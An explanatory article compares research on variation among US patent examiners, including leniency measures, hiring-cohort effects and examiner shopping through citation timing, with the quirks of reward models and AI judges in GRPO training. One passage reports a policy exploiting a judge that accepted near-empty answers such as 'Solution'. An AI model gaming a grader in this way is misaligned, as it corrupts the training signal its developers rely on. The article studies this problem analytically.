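# Optimizing against idiosyncratic graders: what patent examiner studies show about reward models and AI judges

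## How do a patent examiner and an AI judge reach a verdict?

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the application date. In the United States, a patent examiner decides whether an invention qualifies. An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another AI model, and developers use the grades to decide which behavior to strengthen. Examiners and AI judges should both apply a standard that does not depend on who is grading, such as patent law or the correctness of a mathematical answer. Economists and legal scholars have studied examiners for more than twenty years, far longer than anyone has studied AI judges, so their findings may hold some warnings for developers who use AI judges. The comparison is an analogy, and judging where it holds requires some detail about both.

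The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) employed 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal 2024. It received about 527,000 new applications that year and granted about 365,000 patents, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

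### From filing to an examiner's desk

Suppose an inventor has designed a fishing lure with a weight that slides inside its hollow body, so that it casts farther. The two main parts of the patent application are the specification, which describes the lure and how to make it, and the claims, which set the boundaries of what the inventor wants to own. Most of the argument that follows is about the claims. A broad claim, say to any lure with a movable internal weight, would cover many competitors' products, but it would also be easier to defeat because more existing lures would fit it.

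Staff at the office check that the application is complete. After a security review, a contractor classifies it by technology, as with every incoming application, according to the USPTO's (2026) budget request for fiscal 2027. The classification determines which art unit, a team of examiners who handle one area of technology, receives the lure application. *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, by the legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman, puts the size of an art unit at eight to fifteen members. Contractors often get the classification wrong. *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023), from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, put the average error rates of the two firms then doing the work at 19 and 27 percent, against a contractual ceiling of 10 percent.

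The application then goes to an examiner. From late 2000 to 2012, the period covered by *Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2018), the art unit's supervisor chose which one. Some supervisors gave the oldest waiting application to whoever had just finished one. Others matched applications to examiners' expertise, so assignment was not always random, although much of the research assumes it was.

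In October 2020 the USPTO began moving to automated routing. Software compares the classification symbols on an application with each examiner's portfolio and also considers factors such as the size of the examiner's docket. The USPTO's *909 Routing and Docketing of Applications*, a section of its examination manual, describes this as how every new utility application (one that covers how a thing works rather than how it looks) is assigned to an examiner. But that wording dates from July 2022. A month later the office paused the transition because examiners had complained of receiving applications they were not qualified to judge, and in August 2023 the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General reported that the USPTO had no timeline for resuming it.

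An examiner who is assigned a case normally keeps it to the end. *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (Cockburn, Kortum and Stern, 2003) draws on interviews with about 20 current or former examiners and as many patent attorneys. It describes the process as mostly a negotiation between one examiner and one applicant's lawyers.

### Search, rejection and reply

The examiner reads the claims, works out what they cover and searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications. The law requires the invention to be new compared with this prior art and more than an obvious step beyond it. Laws of nature and abstract ideas cannot be patented. The application must also describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to make and use it.

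Novelty and obviousness both depend on what the search finds, and examiners search differently. Cockburn and colleagues describe some who kept their own collections of favorite documents at hand and others who searched widely in journals and foreign databases. An incomplete search helps the applicant. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot set out a reason for refusal in the time available has to grant the patent.

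The examiner reports the result in a first office action, a letter that accepts or rejects the claims and gives reasons. USPTO expects that in fiscal 2027 this letter will arrive an average of about 18 months after filing, and that the case will end after about 25.5 months. Most first actions reject something. Suppose an examiner finds an old patent on a hollow lure with loose shot inside, and rejects the broad claim as not new. The inventor's attorney can argue that the examiner misread the old patent, but is more likely to amend the claim, perhaps by adding a spring that pulls the weight back to the nose after the cast. The new claim covers less, but the old patent no longer defeats it. The great majority of patents go through some narrowing like this before they issue, so how much a grant means depends on what the examiner made the applicant give up.

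The attorney can also ask for an interview, which is a meeting or call with the examiner. In fiscal 2025, examiners held about six interviews for every ten applications that were allowed, abandoned or refiled, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). For fiscal 2026, the office gave examiners one hour of credit for an interview in each round of examination and required a supervisor's approval for time on another. Many attorneys read this as a cap. In July 2026, USPTO told them that second interviews were still available, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026).

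If the reply persuades the examiner, the examiner allows the application, and the patent issues once the applicant pays a fee. Otherwise the examiner sends a final rejection. The applicant can then abandon the application, appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office, or pay for another round on the same application through a request for continued examination. The applicant can also file a continuation, a further application that relies on the description in an earlier one, keeps the earlier filing date and asks for different claims. Righi and Simcoe note that a continuation usually goes to the examiner who handled the original, so what the attorney has learned about that examiner stays useful. With these options, the office in effect cannot reject an applicant for good, and applicants stop when they run out of money or interest.

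### The citation list

Applicants supply some of the prior art themselves. Under the regulation in BitLaw's *37 CFR 1.56*, they must disclose whatever they know to be material to the patentability of their claims, and an applicant who violates this duty through bad faith or intentional misconduct forfeits the patent. Applicants do not have to search for prior art. They meet the duty by submitting an information disclosure statement, a list of citations that the examiner must consider if it arrives in time, for instance within three months of filing under the rule in USPTO's *609 Information Disclosure Statement*.

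Applicants have no incentive in this process to keep their reference lists short. Examiners told GAO that applicants cite large numbers of earlier patents knowing there may not be time to read them all. USPTO officials said applicants do so because they fear being accused of hiding something. Both explanations are plausible, and an outsider looking at a list of 300 references could not tell which applied.

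The citation lists may not change many verdicts. In a USPTO trial in 2024, one group of examiners decided whether applications were patentable before looking at the lists. After looking at them, about 93 percent of the examiners left the first action unchanged. The result is preliminary and comes from a unit of only 36 examiners, but it agrees with earlier research that Frakes and Wasserman summarize. In that research, which sampled 1,564 patents issued in 2007, examiners relied overwhelmingly on prior art they had found themselves.

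### Hours and counts

An examiner has about 20 hours for an average application, and the search alone can take half of them. USPTO sets this quota by allotting each technology between roughly 19 and 35 hours, then adjusting for seniority. In GAO's example, a junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for a fishing lure application, more than double what a colleague at the top grade would get.

The office measures output in units called counts, and each application is worth two. The first office action earns 1.25 counts, and each later step earns at most 0.5, however much new material the applicant has sent in. USPTO told practitioners that in fiscal 2026 an examiner had to reach 100 percent of the output target to be "fully successful", up from 95 percent the year before, and that anything below 90 percent was unacceptable. Examiners can get a little extra time for unusual burdens. For example, a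 citation list of 50 or more references brings one hour, or at most 1.2 minutes per reference.

The argument for quotas is that applications already wait a year and a half for a first reading, and slower examiners would make everyone wait longer. The drawback is that applicants can exploit the time pressure quotas create. An examiner in one of GAO's focus groups described applicants who rewrite all their claims after the first rejection, when the examiner has only four hours left to deal with them.

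### How a model learns from a grader

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. The model in training, called the policy, produces several answers to a prompt, and a grader scores them. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times with other prompts. The scores are the policy's only source of information in this loop about what its developers want.

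For some tasks a short program can do the scoring, by checking whether a number matches or whether code runs. Where that is impossible, developers often use a reward model, which is a model that they have trained to predict human preferences. People look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a model that gives each answer a number r, chosen so that the gap between two numbers predicts which answer people would prefer:

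P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means about 88 percent of choices should favor A. During training, r is the reward, and by then the policy may be producing answers unlike any that people compared.

An AI judge gives its verdict in words instead. Developers hand a language model some instructions for grading, together with the answer to grade. In the arrangement that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, examine, the judge receives a question q, a reference answer a\* that the developers know to be right, and the policy's answer o. It returns one word:

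J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

The AI judge's YES becomes a reward of 1 and its NO a reward of 0. Its advantage over a simple program is that it is more flexible. A competent judge would accept "one half" where a program looking for "0.5" would reject it.

A reward of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, takes account of this by scoring each answer relative to the others for the same prompt. The quantity that drives the training is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

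A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment is proportional to the size of the advantage, within limits on how far the policy can move in one step.

If a judge accepts two of eight answers to a math problem, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the judge accepts only one, that answer's advantage rises to +2.65. The rarer an accepted answer is, the more it influences the update, which is what developers want when the answer is correct. But a wrong answer accepted by mistake gets the same advantage. If the judge accepts all eight answers or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Under GRPO, a grader does harm when it favors one kind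 of bad answer over the rest, but not when it adds the same bonus to every answer, because the average then rises by the same amount.

### The shared problem

An applicant benefits from a grant whether or not the examiner was right to give it. Likewise, training reinforces whatever the judge accepted in a policy's output, right or wrong. Purely random errors would give an applicant or a policy little to exploit, but graders also have quirks, which are stable ways in which one grader's verdicts depart from the standard. One person Cockburn and colleagues interviewed said that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners."

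Zhao and colleagues discovered a quirk in their AI judge when a training run collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" with no solution after it, and the judge kept accepting them. A patent attorney adapts to an examiner knowingly, from experience or records, but the policy needed no knowledge of its judge because training made whichever answers happened to score well more frequent. Both can gain by suiting the grader as well as by meeting the standard, and how much they can gain from suiting the grader depends on how much verdicts differ between graders.

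## How much does the outcome depend on which examiner reads the application?

*Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (Feng and Jaravel, 2020) covers 10,018 US examiners who handled applications between 2001 and 2015. The average examiner granted 55 percent of applications, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across examiners. Grant rates within one standard deviation of the average therefore ranged from 28 to 82 percent.

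Leniency is only one cause of the spread in these raw figures. Some examiners work on technologies where most applications succeed. Others had decided so few cases that luck could have changed their rate a lot. Much of the effort in this research goes into measuring how much of the spread remains after accounting for such causes.

### Measuring leniency

The usual measure is the leave-one-out grant rate. Suppose the examiner of the fishing lure has decided 100 applications and granted 80, the lure among them. A researcher who wants to know how lenient this examiner was toward the lure's inventor has to set the lure aside, because its own result would otherwise count as part of its explanation. That leaves 79 grants in 99 decisions, or 79.8 percent. In general, for application i and examiner j,

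L_ij = (G_j − g_i) / (N_j − 1)

where G_j is the number of grants, N_j the number of decisions, and g_i is 1 if the examiner granted application i and 0 otherwise. The adjustment is tiny here. For an examiner with four grants in five decisions it would be large, since the rate drops from 80 to 75 percent when the application in question was one of the four.

An examiner's grant rate means little unless it is compared with the rates of colleagues in the same art unit and year, who see similar technology under the same policies. The rate counts abandoned applications as refusals because unsuccessful applications end in abandonment. A few applicants give up for reasons unrelated to the examiner, such as bankruptcy. These cases lower every examiner's rate a little, but they distort the comparison only if some examiners get more of them than others.

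Luck is harder to deal with. If every examiner applied the same standard and would grant 55 percent of applications in the long run, about a tenth of them would still have granted three or fewer of their first ten, and another tenth eight or more. A table of their grant rates would seem to show strict and lenient examiners where there were none. The standard deviation from luck alone is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true grant rate and n the number of cases. In this example, that is 16 percentage points after ten cases and 5 after a hundred. The median examiner in Feng and Jaravel's data had processed 119 applications, so luck can explain little of the spread among examiners with ordinary caseloads, but much of it among newcomers.

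Statisticians correct for this with shrinkage, which pulls each examiner's figure toward the average and pulls harder when the figure rests on fewer cases. Feng and Jaravel start from v_j, the average amount by which examiner j's results differ from what is normal for the art unit and year. They multiply it by the share of the variance that reflects real differences:

estimate_j = [σ² / var(v_j)] × v_j

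Here σ² is the variance of the true differences between examiners, and var(v_j) is σ² plus the variance due to luck. They find σ² by measuring how closely an examiner's average in one year tracks that examiner's average in the next. Luck in 2005 does not carry over to 2006, so anything that persists must come from the examiner or from the kind of cases the examiner gets.

If the true standard deviation between examiners were 15 percentage points, an examiner whose grant rate is 25 points above that of colleagues would get an estimate of about +12 points after ten cases and +22.5 after a hundred.

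Feng and Jaravel tested shrinkage by splitting their patents into two random halves and using one half to predict the other. They tested outcomes after grant, such as lawsuits, but not grant rates. With shrinkage, a predicted one-point difference between examiners matched a difference of about one point in the other half. Without it, a one-point difference in lawsuit rates predicted a difference of only about a tenth of a point. Lawsuits are an extreme case because they are rare, and the problem is milder for grants, which are more common. Still, a published list of the "toughest" examiners that ignores the number of cases behind each rate will have newcomers at both ends.

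### Experience and hiring year

*Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) followed 9,960 applications from their filing in January 2001 to June 2008. By then 72 percent had become patents, 27 percent had been abandoned and about 1 percent were still pending. The 2,797 examiners averaged three to four of these applications each, far too few to score examiners individually, so Lemley and Sampat grouped them by experience and compared the groups within art units.

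Examiners in their first two years granted about 66 percent of applications. On similar applications, those with two to four years of experience granted 6 percentage points more, and veterans with at least eight years granted 11 points more. Among applications that became patents, beginners granted about 10 percent at the first reading, without a rejection, and veterans granted 13 points more. Veterans also cited 1.7 fewer earlier patents than beginners, who cited about 6.5.

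Lemley and Sampat doubt that senior examiners grant more often because they find the patentable part of an invention faster and negotiate better claims. They point out that an examiner who grants at the first reading has not negotiated anything. Senior examiners also get fewer hours per application, which pushes them toward granting.

It is also possible that experience matters little. Everyone with eight years at the office in 2001 had joined by the early 1990s, and the office may have taught recruits to be more generous then. A single month of applications cannot separate the two explanations. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman (2016) tried to do so by matching personnel records to 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. They compared examiners by hiring year, controlling for experience, the year of the decision and characteristics of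 the application. The grant rate of examiners hired in 1993 was about 11 percentage points higher than that of examiners hired in the late 2000s.

Frakes and Wasserman's explanation is that examiners pick up a style when they start and then keep it. In the 1990s the office saw its job as helping applicants get patents. It became much stricter from about 2003, when it expanded its checks on examiners' work. In 2009 a new director told staff that "Patent quality does not equal rejection." Grant rates fell among all examiners during the strict years, but examiners hired in those years started with lower rates than colleagues hired earlier, and their rates stayed lower. Training may have strengthened the effect. Until 2006 recruits got two or three weeks of formal instruction before joining an art unit, and from then on they attended an eight-month academy.

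The exact size of the hiring-year effect is uncertain, even with data on 1.4 million applications. An examiner's hiring year plus years of experience equals the year of the decision, so no dataset can separate the effects of all three without a further assumption, such as that experience stops mattering after a certain point. Adding the two 11-point gaps together could also count some of the same effect twice, because Lemley and Sampat's veterans were hired in the same generous years.

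### What the examiner makes the applicant give up

An examiner's grant rate does not measure how much the examiner made applicants narrow their claims, for example whether the lure's inventor had to add the spring to the claim.

Lichtman (2004), in *Rethinking Prosecution History Estoppel*, measured how much claims changed during examination by counting words. For published applications that had become patents, he calculated a rate of change by counting the distinct words added to or dropped from the claims and dividing by the number of distinct words in the original claims. Within each of ten technology classes, he then compared examiners who had at least ten applications. The differences between examiners were statistically significant at the 5 percent level in eight of the ten classes. The gap between examiners at the 75th and 25th percentiles averaged about two-thirds of the typical rate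 of change in the class.

That last figure is probably too high. Lichtman had 2,282 applications for 122 examiners or pairs of examiners, an average of fewer than 19 each, and he did not apply shrinkage. He himself calls the magnitudes imprecise. A word count also doesn't distinguish the correction of a typing error from a real concession. The finding that examiners differ is much more reliable than the estimate of how much they differ. The differences matter in court, where judges presume that an owner who changed a claim to get a patent gave up whatever the change excluded.

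Cockburn and colleagues found smaller effects a year earlier with a different method. They started from 182 patents whose validity the federal appeals court for patent cases decided between 1997 and 2000, identified the 196 examiners involved, and collected all 298,441 patents those examiners had handled since 1976. The examiner's identity explained 3 percent of the variance in the number of claims, 8 percent in approval time, and 12 percent in how often later patents cited the patent. Most of the variation therefore came from other sources, presumably the inventions and the applicants.

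Yet the examiner's habits were related to whether a patent survived in court. The court upheld 48 percent of the 182 patents. When an examiner's patents drew one standard deviation more citations than usual, the chance of the court upholding the patent was about 14 percentage points lower. Citations may be high because the examiner allows broad claims that later inventors cannot avoid, or because the examiner works in a fast-moving field. The relationship grew stronger when Cockburn and colleagues controlled for technology, which supports the first explanation, though the evidence is thin because it comes from only 182 unusual patents. They found no link between an examiner's experience and validity.

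Feng and Jaravel compared examiners in the same art unit and year, estimating each patent's value from how the owner's share price moved on the day of the grant. A difference of one standard deviation between examiners was associated with a difference of about $3.3 million in patent value, or 41 percent of the average. Controlling for the examiner's grant rate hardly changed this, so an applicant who looks only at grant rates misses a large part of an examiner's effect on a patent's value. Some patent buyers seem to have noticed, since they disproportionately buy patents granted by examiners who demand few changes.

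More recently, Metro, Moshiri and Avery (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, volume 38) found that owners did worse in infringement cases when the patent had gone through more office actions, as one would expect if each round narrows the claims. But the examiner's toughness had no significant effect on infringement results overall. Toughness may matter less than the earlier studies imply. Owners may also choose which patents to fight over, so that disputes over the weakest patents granted by lenient examiners settle early or never reach a judge. Any study that relies on court cases, including Cockburn and colleagues', has this problem.

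### Did lenient examiners simply get better applications?

All these comparisons would be misleading if strong applications tended to go to particular examiners. Lemley and Sampat asked about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors in writing whether this happens. They learned that most supervisors sorted applications by subclass, a narrow technical category, and then assigned them by the last digit of the serial number, which depends only on the order in which applications reach the office. They also found that veterans and beginners received applications of similar length, with no consistent difference in the number of countries where the applicants had filed. If supervisors did sort by difficulty, they would probably give the hard cases to veterans, which would lower the veterans' grant rate.

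Righi and Simcoe tested the assumption on a much larger scale, with 2,717,032 applications and 12,338 examiners. If an examiner handles a tenth of an art unit's applications, then under random assignment that examiner should get about a tenth of the applications in each subclass too. One of their tests measures the departure from this:

D = Σ_r p_r ln(p_r / q_r)

For each examiner r, p_r is the share of the subclass's applications that went to that examiner, and q_r is the examiner's share of all the art unit's applications. D is zero when the shares match and rises as a subclass's applications become concentrated among a few examiners. At the threshold Righi and Simcoe chose, random assignment would fail this test about 1 percent of the time, but the actual failure rate was 27.5 percent. It was 59 percent in chemical and materials engineering and only 2 percent in computer architecture,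 software and security.

Such specialization contaminates the leave-one-out grant rate. Suppose the chance of a grant is θ_j + η_c, where θ_j is the examiner's leniency and η_c depends on the subclass. An examiner's grant rate then measures

θ_j + (average of η_c over the examiner's cases)

If two examiners are equally strict but one works in a subclass where grants are ten percentage points more common, that examiner will look ten points more lenient. Controlling for the subclass of the application at hand does not fully correct this, because the examiner's grant rate still depends on the subclasses of their other cases.

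The damage appears to be limited, though. When Righi and Simcoe added subclass controls, the relationship between an examiner's measured leniency and the outcome of an application changed by only 5 to 10 percent in the full sample. They found little sign that supervisors steered the broadest or most widely filed applications to particular examiners. Specialists were somewhat stricter, with a grant rate 3 points lower for each standard deviation of specialization, perhaps because they know where to find the prior art. Righi and Simcoe worry about the sorting that no control captures, because even within a subclass, applications with similar wording were more likely to go to the same examiner.

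Feng and Jaravel answered with two tests for arbitrary assignment of applications to examiners. The first uses serial numbers. In an art unit that assigns applications by last digit, one examiner might get all those ending in 3 and 4, so last digits cluster by examiner, as subclasses do when examiners specialize. They tested 7,695 combinations of art unit and year and found this clustering, at the 1 percent significance level, in 1,456, where chance alone would have produced about 77. Of 710 art units, 249 showed it in at least one year.

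Feng and Jaravel then repeated their main estimates in those art units alone. A difference of one standard deviation between examiners was now associated with a 44 percent difference in patent value, up from 41 percent. The figure fell from 64 to 56 percent for lawsuits by ordinary companies and from 24 to 21 percent for citations. They consider the results similar, which is true for these three outcomes, but the estimate for purchases by firms that buy patents to assert them fell more, from 63 to 40 percent.

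Assigning applications by last digit is close to a lottery, because an applicant cannot choose the digit to suit the content of the invention. But examiners in an art unit with bunched digits can still specialize if supervisors sort applications by subclass first and use the digits afterward, as most of Lemley and Sampat's interviewees described. Specialization is less of a concern in information technology, since Righi and Simcoe found little of it in most of that area. Feng and Jaravel's separate estimates for information technology show examiner effects on citations and lawsuits about as large as in the full sample, although the effect on patent value was much smaller, at 16 percent. Feng and Jaravel attribute the smaller effect to a real difference between technologies.

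The second test is based on how busy examiners are, and it works even where they specialize. An examiner who has just closed several cases is more likely to get the next one. For each new application, Feng and Jaravel calculated every examiner's chance of receiving it from the number of cases that examiner had closed in the previous two weeks. They then averaged the examiners' habits, weighted by those chances, to predict how the application would be treated based only on when it arrived. Applications that arrived when lenient examiners were more likely to be free tended to get examiners who asked for fewer changes, and firms that assert patents bought more of the resulting patents. The test relies on the assumption that inventions arriving in one week are no different from those arriving in the next, which seems reasonable within a single art unit and year.

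Both tests cover what happened to patents after they issued, so neither directly tests differences in grant rates. The best evidence on those differences is still the small effect of Righi and Simcoe's subclass controls, together with Lemley and Sampat's checks. All this evidence makes it hard to believe that sorting explains most of the variation between examiners. It gives much less support to a leniency score for an individual examiner in a chemistry unit. Scores from recent years may be even harder to interpret, because the office's routing software deliberately matches applications to examiners' portfolios.

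### Three ways in which graders differ

A grant rate reduces an examiner to one number. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), a book about why professionals disagree over the same case, divide such disagreement into three parts. Applied to patents, an examiner's inclination to grant is the merit of the application plus

severity + reaction to this application's features + effect of the occasion

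Severity is how strict or generous an examiner is across all cases. The second part is an examiner's stable reactions to particular features of an application. For example, one examiner may distrust claims that describe an invention by what it does, while a colleague objects to them only if the search finds a close match. The third is whatever changes from day to day, such as fatigue or an approaching quota deadline.

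Two examiners who each grant 60 percent of applications could disagree about most of the ones they read, if one is hard on software and the other on mechanical devices. The leave-one-out rate would not show this difference. An examiner's overall severity is useful to an applicant who can influence only which examiner gets the case, but an applicant who already has an examiner and wants to tailor the claims needs to know how that examiner reacts to particular features. The same distinction matters when training a model, because GRPO cancels out a reward model's overall severity but not its reactions to features, such as giving extra points for confident wording.

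Most patent studies measure examiners' severity. Schuster (2023), in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes*, separately measured how readily examiners reject applications for lack of novelty and for obviousness. Examiners varied about as much on one ground as on the other. However, he found some evidence that as examiners gain experience, they become more alike in their novelty rejections and less alike in their obviousness rejections. One possible reason is that novelty has a clearer answer, since the examiner has to find a single earlier document that contains the whole invention. Examiners have to use more judgment to decide whether a step would have been obvious to a skilled person, and those who spend years doing so largely alone may each develop their own standard. That would fit Frakes and Wasserman's account of examiner styles that persist.

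Schuster's two measures are still averages over many applications, so they show only roughly how examiners react to an application's features. They cannot show how much an examiner's decision on the same application would vary from one occasion to another. Measuring that would require giving the same examiner the same application twice without the examiner noticing, and patent records contain no such repeats. A developer can easily run this experiment on an AI judge by submitting the same answer a hundred times.

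### Were the strict examiners right?

When examiners apply different standards, some of them must be wrong, but the differences alone don't show which. Lemley and Sampat say they cannot tell from their data whether experienced examiners or beginners had the better standard. To help answer this, researchers have studied inventions whose applicants also applied to the European Patent Office.

Schuster treats the European decision as correct and finds that strict examiners matched it more often. This held for examiners strict on novelty and for those strict on obviousness, and for grants as well as refusals. Lemley and Sampat's earlier comparison is consistent with this. Experienced and new American examiners were about equally likely to grant patents that the European office had granted, but the experienced examiners were more likely to grant those it had refused.

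Agreement with the European office is an imperfect measure of an American examiner's skill, because it also depends on how strict the examiner is. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, the American office granted 525 of the 869 applications that the European office had rejected, and turned down 128 of the 1,271 that it had granted. Four out of five disagreements were therefore American grants, so an examiner who was stricter with every applicant would match the European results more often without being any better at telling good inventions from bad ones.

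Lemley and Sampat were also reluctant to treat the European benchmark as a gold standard, because the European office has faced its own complaints about lax patents. If that office is too lax, some applications that both offices granted should have been rejected, and the comparison understates how often the lenient American examiners were wrong. If it is too strict, some of the veterans' extra grants were correct.

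## Can applicants influence which examiner they get?

Applicants cannot ask for a lenient examiner, but they write the application, and its contents largely determine where it goes. Examiner shopping means writing the application to raise the chance of getting a lenient examiner. An applicant can try this within an art unit by choosing which earlier patents to cite at the start, or aim for a different art unit by choosing words that make the invention look like one technology rather than another.

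### Citing the lenient examiner's patents first

Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?*, studied 9,763 US applications from 2000 to 2006. They argue that the patents an applicant cites influence which examiner gets the application, and that some firms time their citations to take advantage of this.

In those years, an art unit's supervisor chose the examiner. The front page of every US patent lists its examiner, so a list of similar earlier patents also identifies examiners who already know the technology. A supervisor looking for expertise had a reason to pick one of them.

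Suppose the attorney for the fishing lure knows of five relevant earlier patents. A lenient examiner handled three of them, and a strict colleague handled the other two. The attorney files the application with an information disclosure statement that lists only the first three. The supervisor sees that the lure resembles the lenient examiner's past cases and assigns the application to that examiner. The attorney then files a second statement listing the other two patents. The examiner must consider any statement filed before the first office action, and that action usually takes many months, so the attorney has disclosed everything in time.

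In Barber and Diestre's sample, firms were more likely to include a patent in the original statement if a lenient examiner had reviewed it, and to hold it back for a later statement if a tough examiner had.

Barber and Diestre expected firms to shop for examiners where a grant was especially valuable and a lawsuit unlikely, because a lenient examiner tends to grant weaker patents, which are more likely to end up in court and to lose there. The data supported this. The firms that shopped for examiners faced patent thickets, which are fields where many companies hold overlapping patents, and were developing strategically important technologies. They did it mainly where litigation was infrequent. Barber and Diestre think weak patents therefore accumulate in fields where few people challenge them.

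These conditions matter because late citations often have an innocent explanation. An attorney may learn of an earlier patent only when a foreign patent office sends a search report, months after the US filing. That would explain why some citations come late, but not why the late ones would come disproportionately from tough examiners. The pattern would be even harder to explain this way if it appeared mainly where lawsuits are rare. An innocent explanation is still possible if, for example, tough examiners work in areas of a technology where documents are harder to find. But it would have to account for the whole pattern, and deliberate timing does so more simply.

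### How much could it gain?

Citations can only shift the odds of getting a particular examiner. The increase in the chance of a grant is roughly

gain = Δp × (g_L − g_O)

where Δp is the increase in the chance of getting the lenient examiner, g_L is that examiner's chance of granting the application, and g_O is the average chance among the others in the art unit. Take a unit of ten examiners in which the lenient one would grant the lure with a probability of 75 percent and the others with an average of 55 percent. If well-chosen citations doubled the chance of getting the lenient examiner, from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of a grant would rise by 2 percentage points.

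An individual inventor would hardly notice 2 points, but a company that files 500 such applications would get about ten more patents. The extra cost would be almost nothing, since its attorneys have to list the citations anyway. The company also deals with the same few examiners repeatedly, so it has a good idea of which ones are lenient. In a patent thicket, where companies often use their patents to bargain with each other, ten more may be worth having even if some are weak.

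The numbers in this example are invented, and the real Δp must have varied a lot with the supervisor. In some of the art units that Lemley and Sampat's interviewees described, supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number, so citations could have had little effect on their choices. Citations could have mattered more where supervisors matched applications to examiners' expertise. Righi and Simcoe's results on specialization suggest that this was common in chemistry and rare in most computer technology.

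Evidence that firms tried to get lenient examiners also doesn't show that they succeeded. A firm whose first citations came mostly from a lenient examiner might have received that examiner anyway, because that examiner usually handled its type of invention. To isolate the effect of citation timing, a study would need to compare applications for similar inventions, in the same art unit and month, that cited the same patents in a different order.

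### Is a late citation a hidden one?

Economists had already argued over whether applicants manipulate their citations. Lampe (2012), in *Strategic Citation*, concluded from citation data that applicants withhold between 21 and 33 percent of relevant citations. The size of a firm's patent portfolio and indicators of a patent's value helped explain who withheld more. Firms were significantly less likely to withhold a citation on applications for chemical and drug patents.

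This is a serious accusation, since an applicant who hides material prior art in bad faith can lose the patent. Marco, Younge and Kuhn (2023) reject it in *Strategic Citation*, a reassessment that reuses Lampe's title. They argue that Lampe's design fits neither the legal standard nor normal practice, including how courts identify strategic withholding. They also assembled more comprehensive data and found no evidence that applicants withhold citations.

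The legal standard covers only what applicants know to be material. If a relevant patent is missing from an applicant's list, the applicant may not have known about it or may have considered it irrelevant. A researcher has to rule out both possibilities to show that the applicant withheld the patent.

Barber and Diestre claim instead that applicants do disclose the tough examiner's patents to the office, but later. A dataset that records whether an applicant cited a document, but not when, would count the lure's attorney as having disclosed all five patents. So the main finding of Marco and colleagues is consistent with examiner shopping. A firm may get a more lenient examiner by delaying a citation, and it avoids the large risk to its patent that comes with hiding a document the examiner may find anyway.

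Marco and colleagues fault Lampe for reading intent into citation patterns without enough regard for how patent attorneys work, and part of that objection applies to Barber and Diestre, who also infer intent from citation patterns. Their inference is safer in one respect, because it doesn't depend on what the applicant knew at filing and then concealed. But it assumes that late citations of tough examiners' patents are deliberate, and routine office practice could produce some of them.

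The method may also be out of date. When the USPTO's newer routing software assigns an application, it uses classification symbols, so a list of citations has no obvious way to influence the choice of examiner. The wording of the application still affects the assignment, because the classification depends on it.

### Wording an application for another art unit

Many inventions could plausibly be assigned to more than one art unit. A system that lets drivers pay for parking by phone involves wireless communication, data security and billing. If the attorney describes it mainly as a way to authenticate a device over a network, it may go to an examiner who specializes in networks or security. If the attorney describes it as a way to collect parking fees, it will probably go to a business-method unit.

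Business-method units examine inventions in areas such as finance, advertising and online shopping. They belong to Technology Center 3600, one of the USPTO's large groups of art units, and many of their applications fall into class 705 of the older classification system. Attorneys had a reason to avoid these units as early as 2000, when the office began giving business-method patents an extra review. They had a much stronger reason after June 2014, when the Supreme Court decided *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*.

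Alice's patents covered a way to use a computer as a go-between in financial transactions, so that neither side could take the money without paying its share. The Court held them invalid, using a test with two steps:

1. Is the claim directed to something that nobody can patent, such as an abstract idea?
2. If so, does the claim add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable invention?

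The Court did not define "abstract idea", so examiners had to decide for themselves what counted as one. The USPTO sent them instructions within a week and fuller guidance that December.

In *Adjusting to Alice*, Toole and Pairolero (2020), two economists at the patent office, compared first office actions in 33 technology classes that had been involved in court cases about abstract ideas with those in 382 other classes. In the affected classes, the share of first actions that rejected an application as ineligible for a patent rose from 21 percent before the Alice decision to 28 percent after it. In the other classes, it rose from 5.4 to 6.2 percent. After controlling for the examiner, the technology and the breadth of the claims, they estimated that the decision raised the probability of such a rejection by 4.7 percentage points in the affected classes.

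Examiners also disagreed more after *Alice*. For each examiner, Toole and Pairolero calculated the share of first actions that contained an eligibility rejection, and measured how much these shares varied within a technology class. The average variance in the affected classes rose from 0.091 to 0.123, or from a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points to about 35. Some of this variation is due to chance, which matters more when each examiner's share is based on fewer cases. That happened over time because they used only applications filed before the decision, and fewer of these remained. They controlled for this, and when they also dropped the last year of data, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

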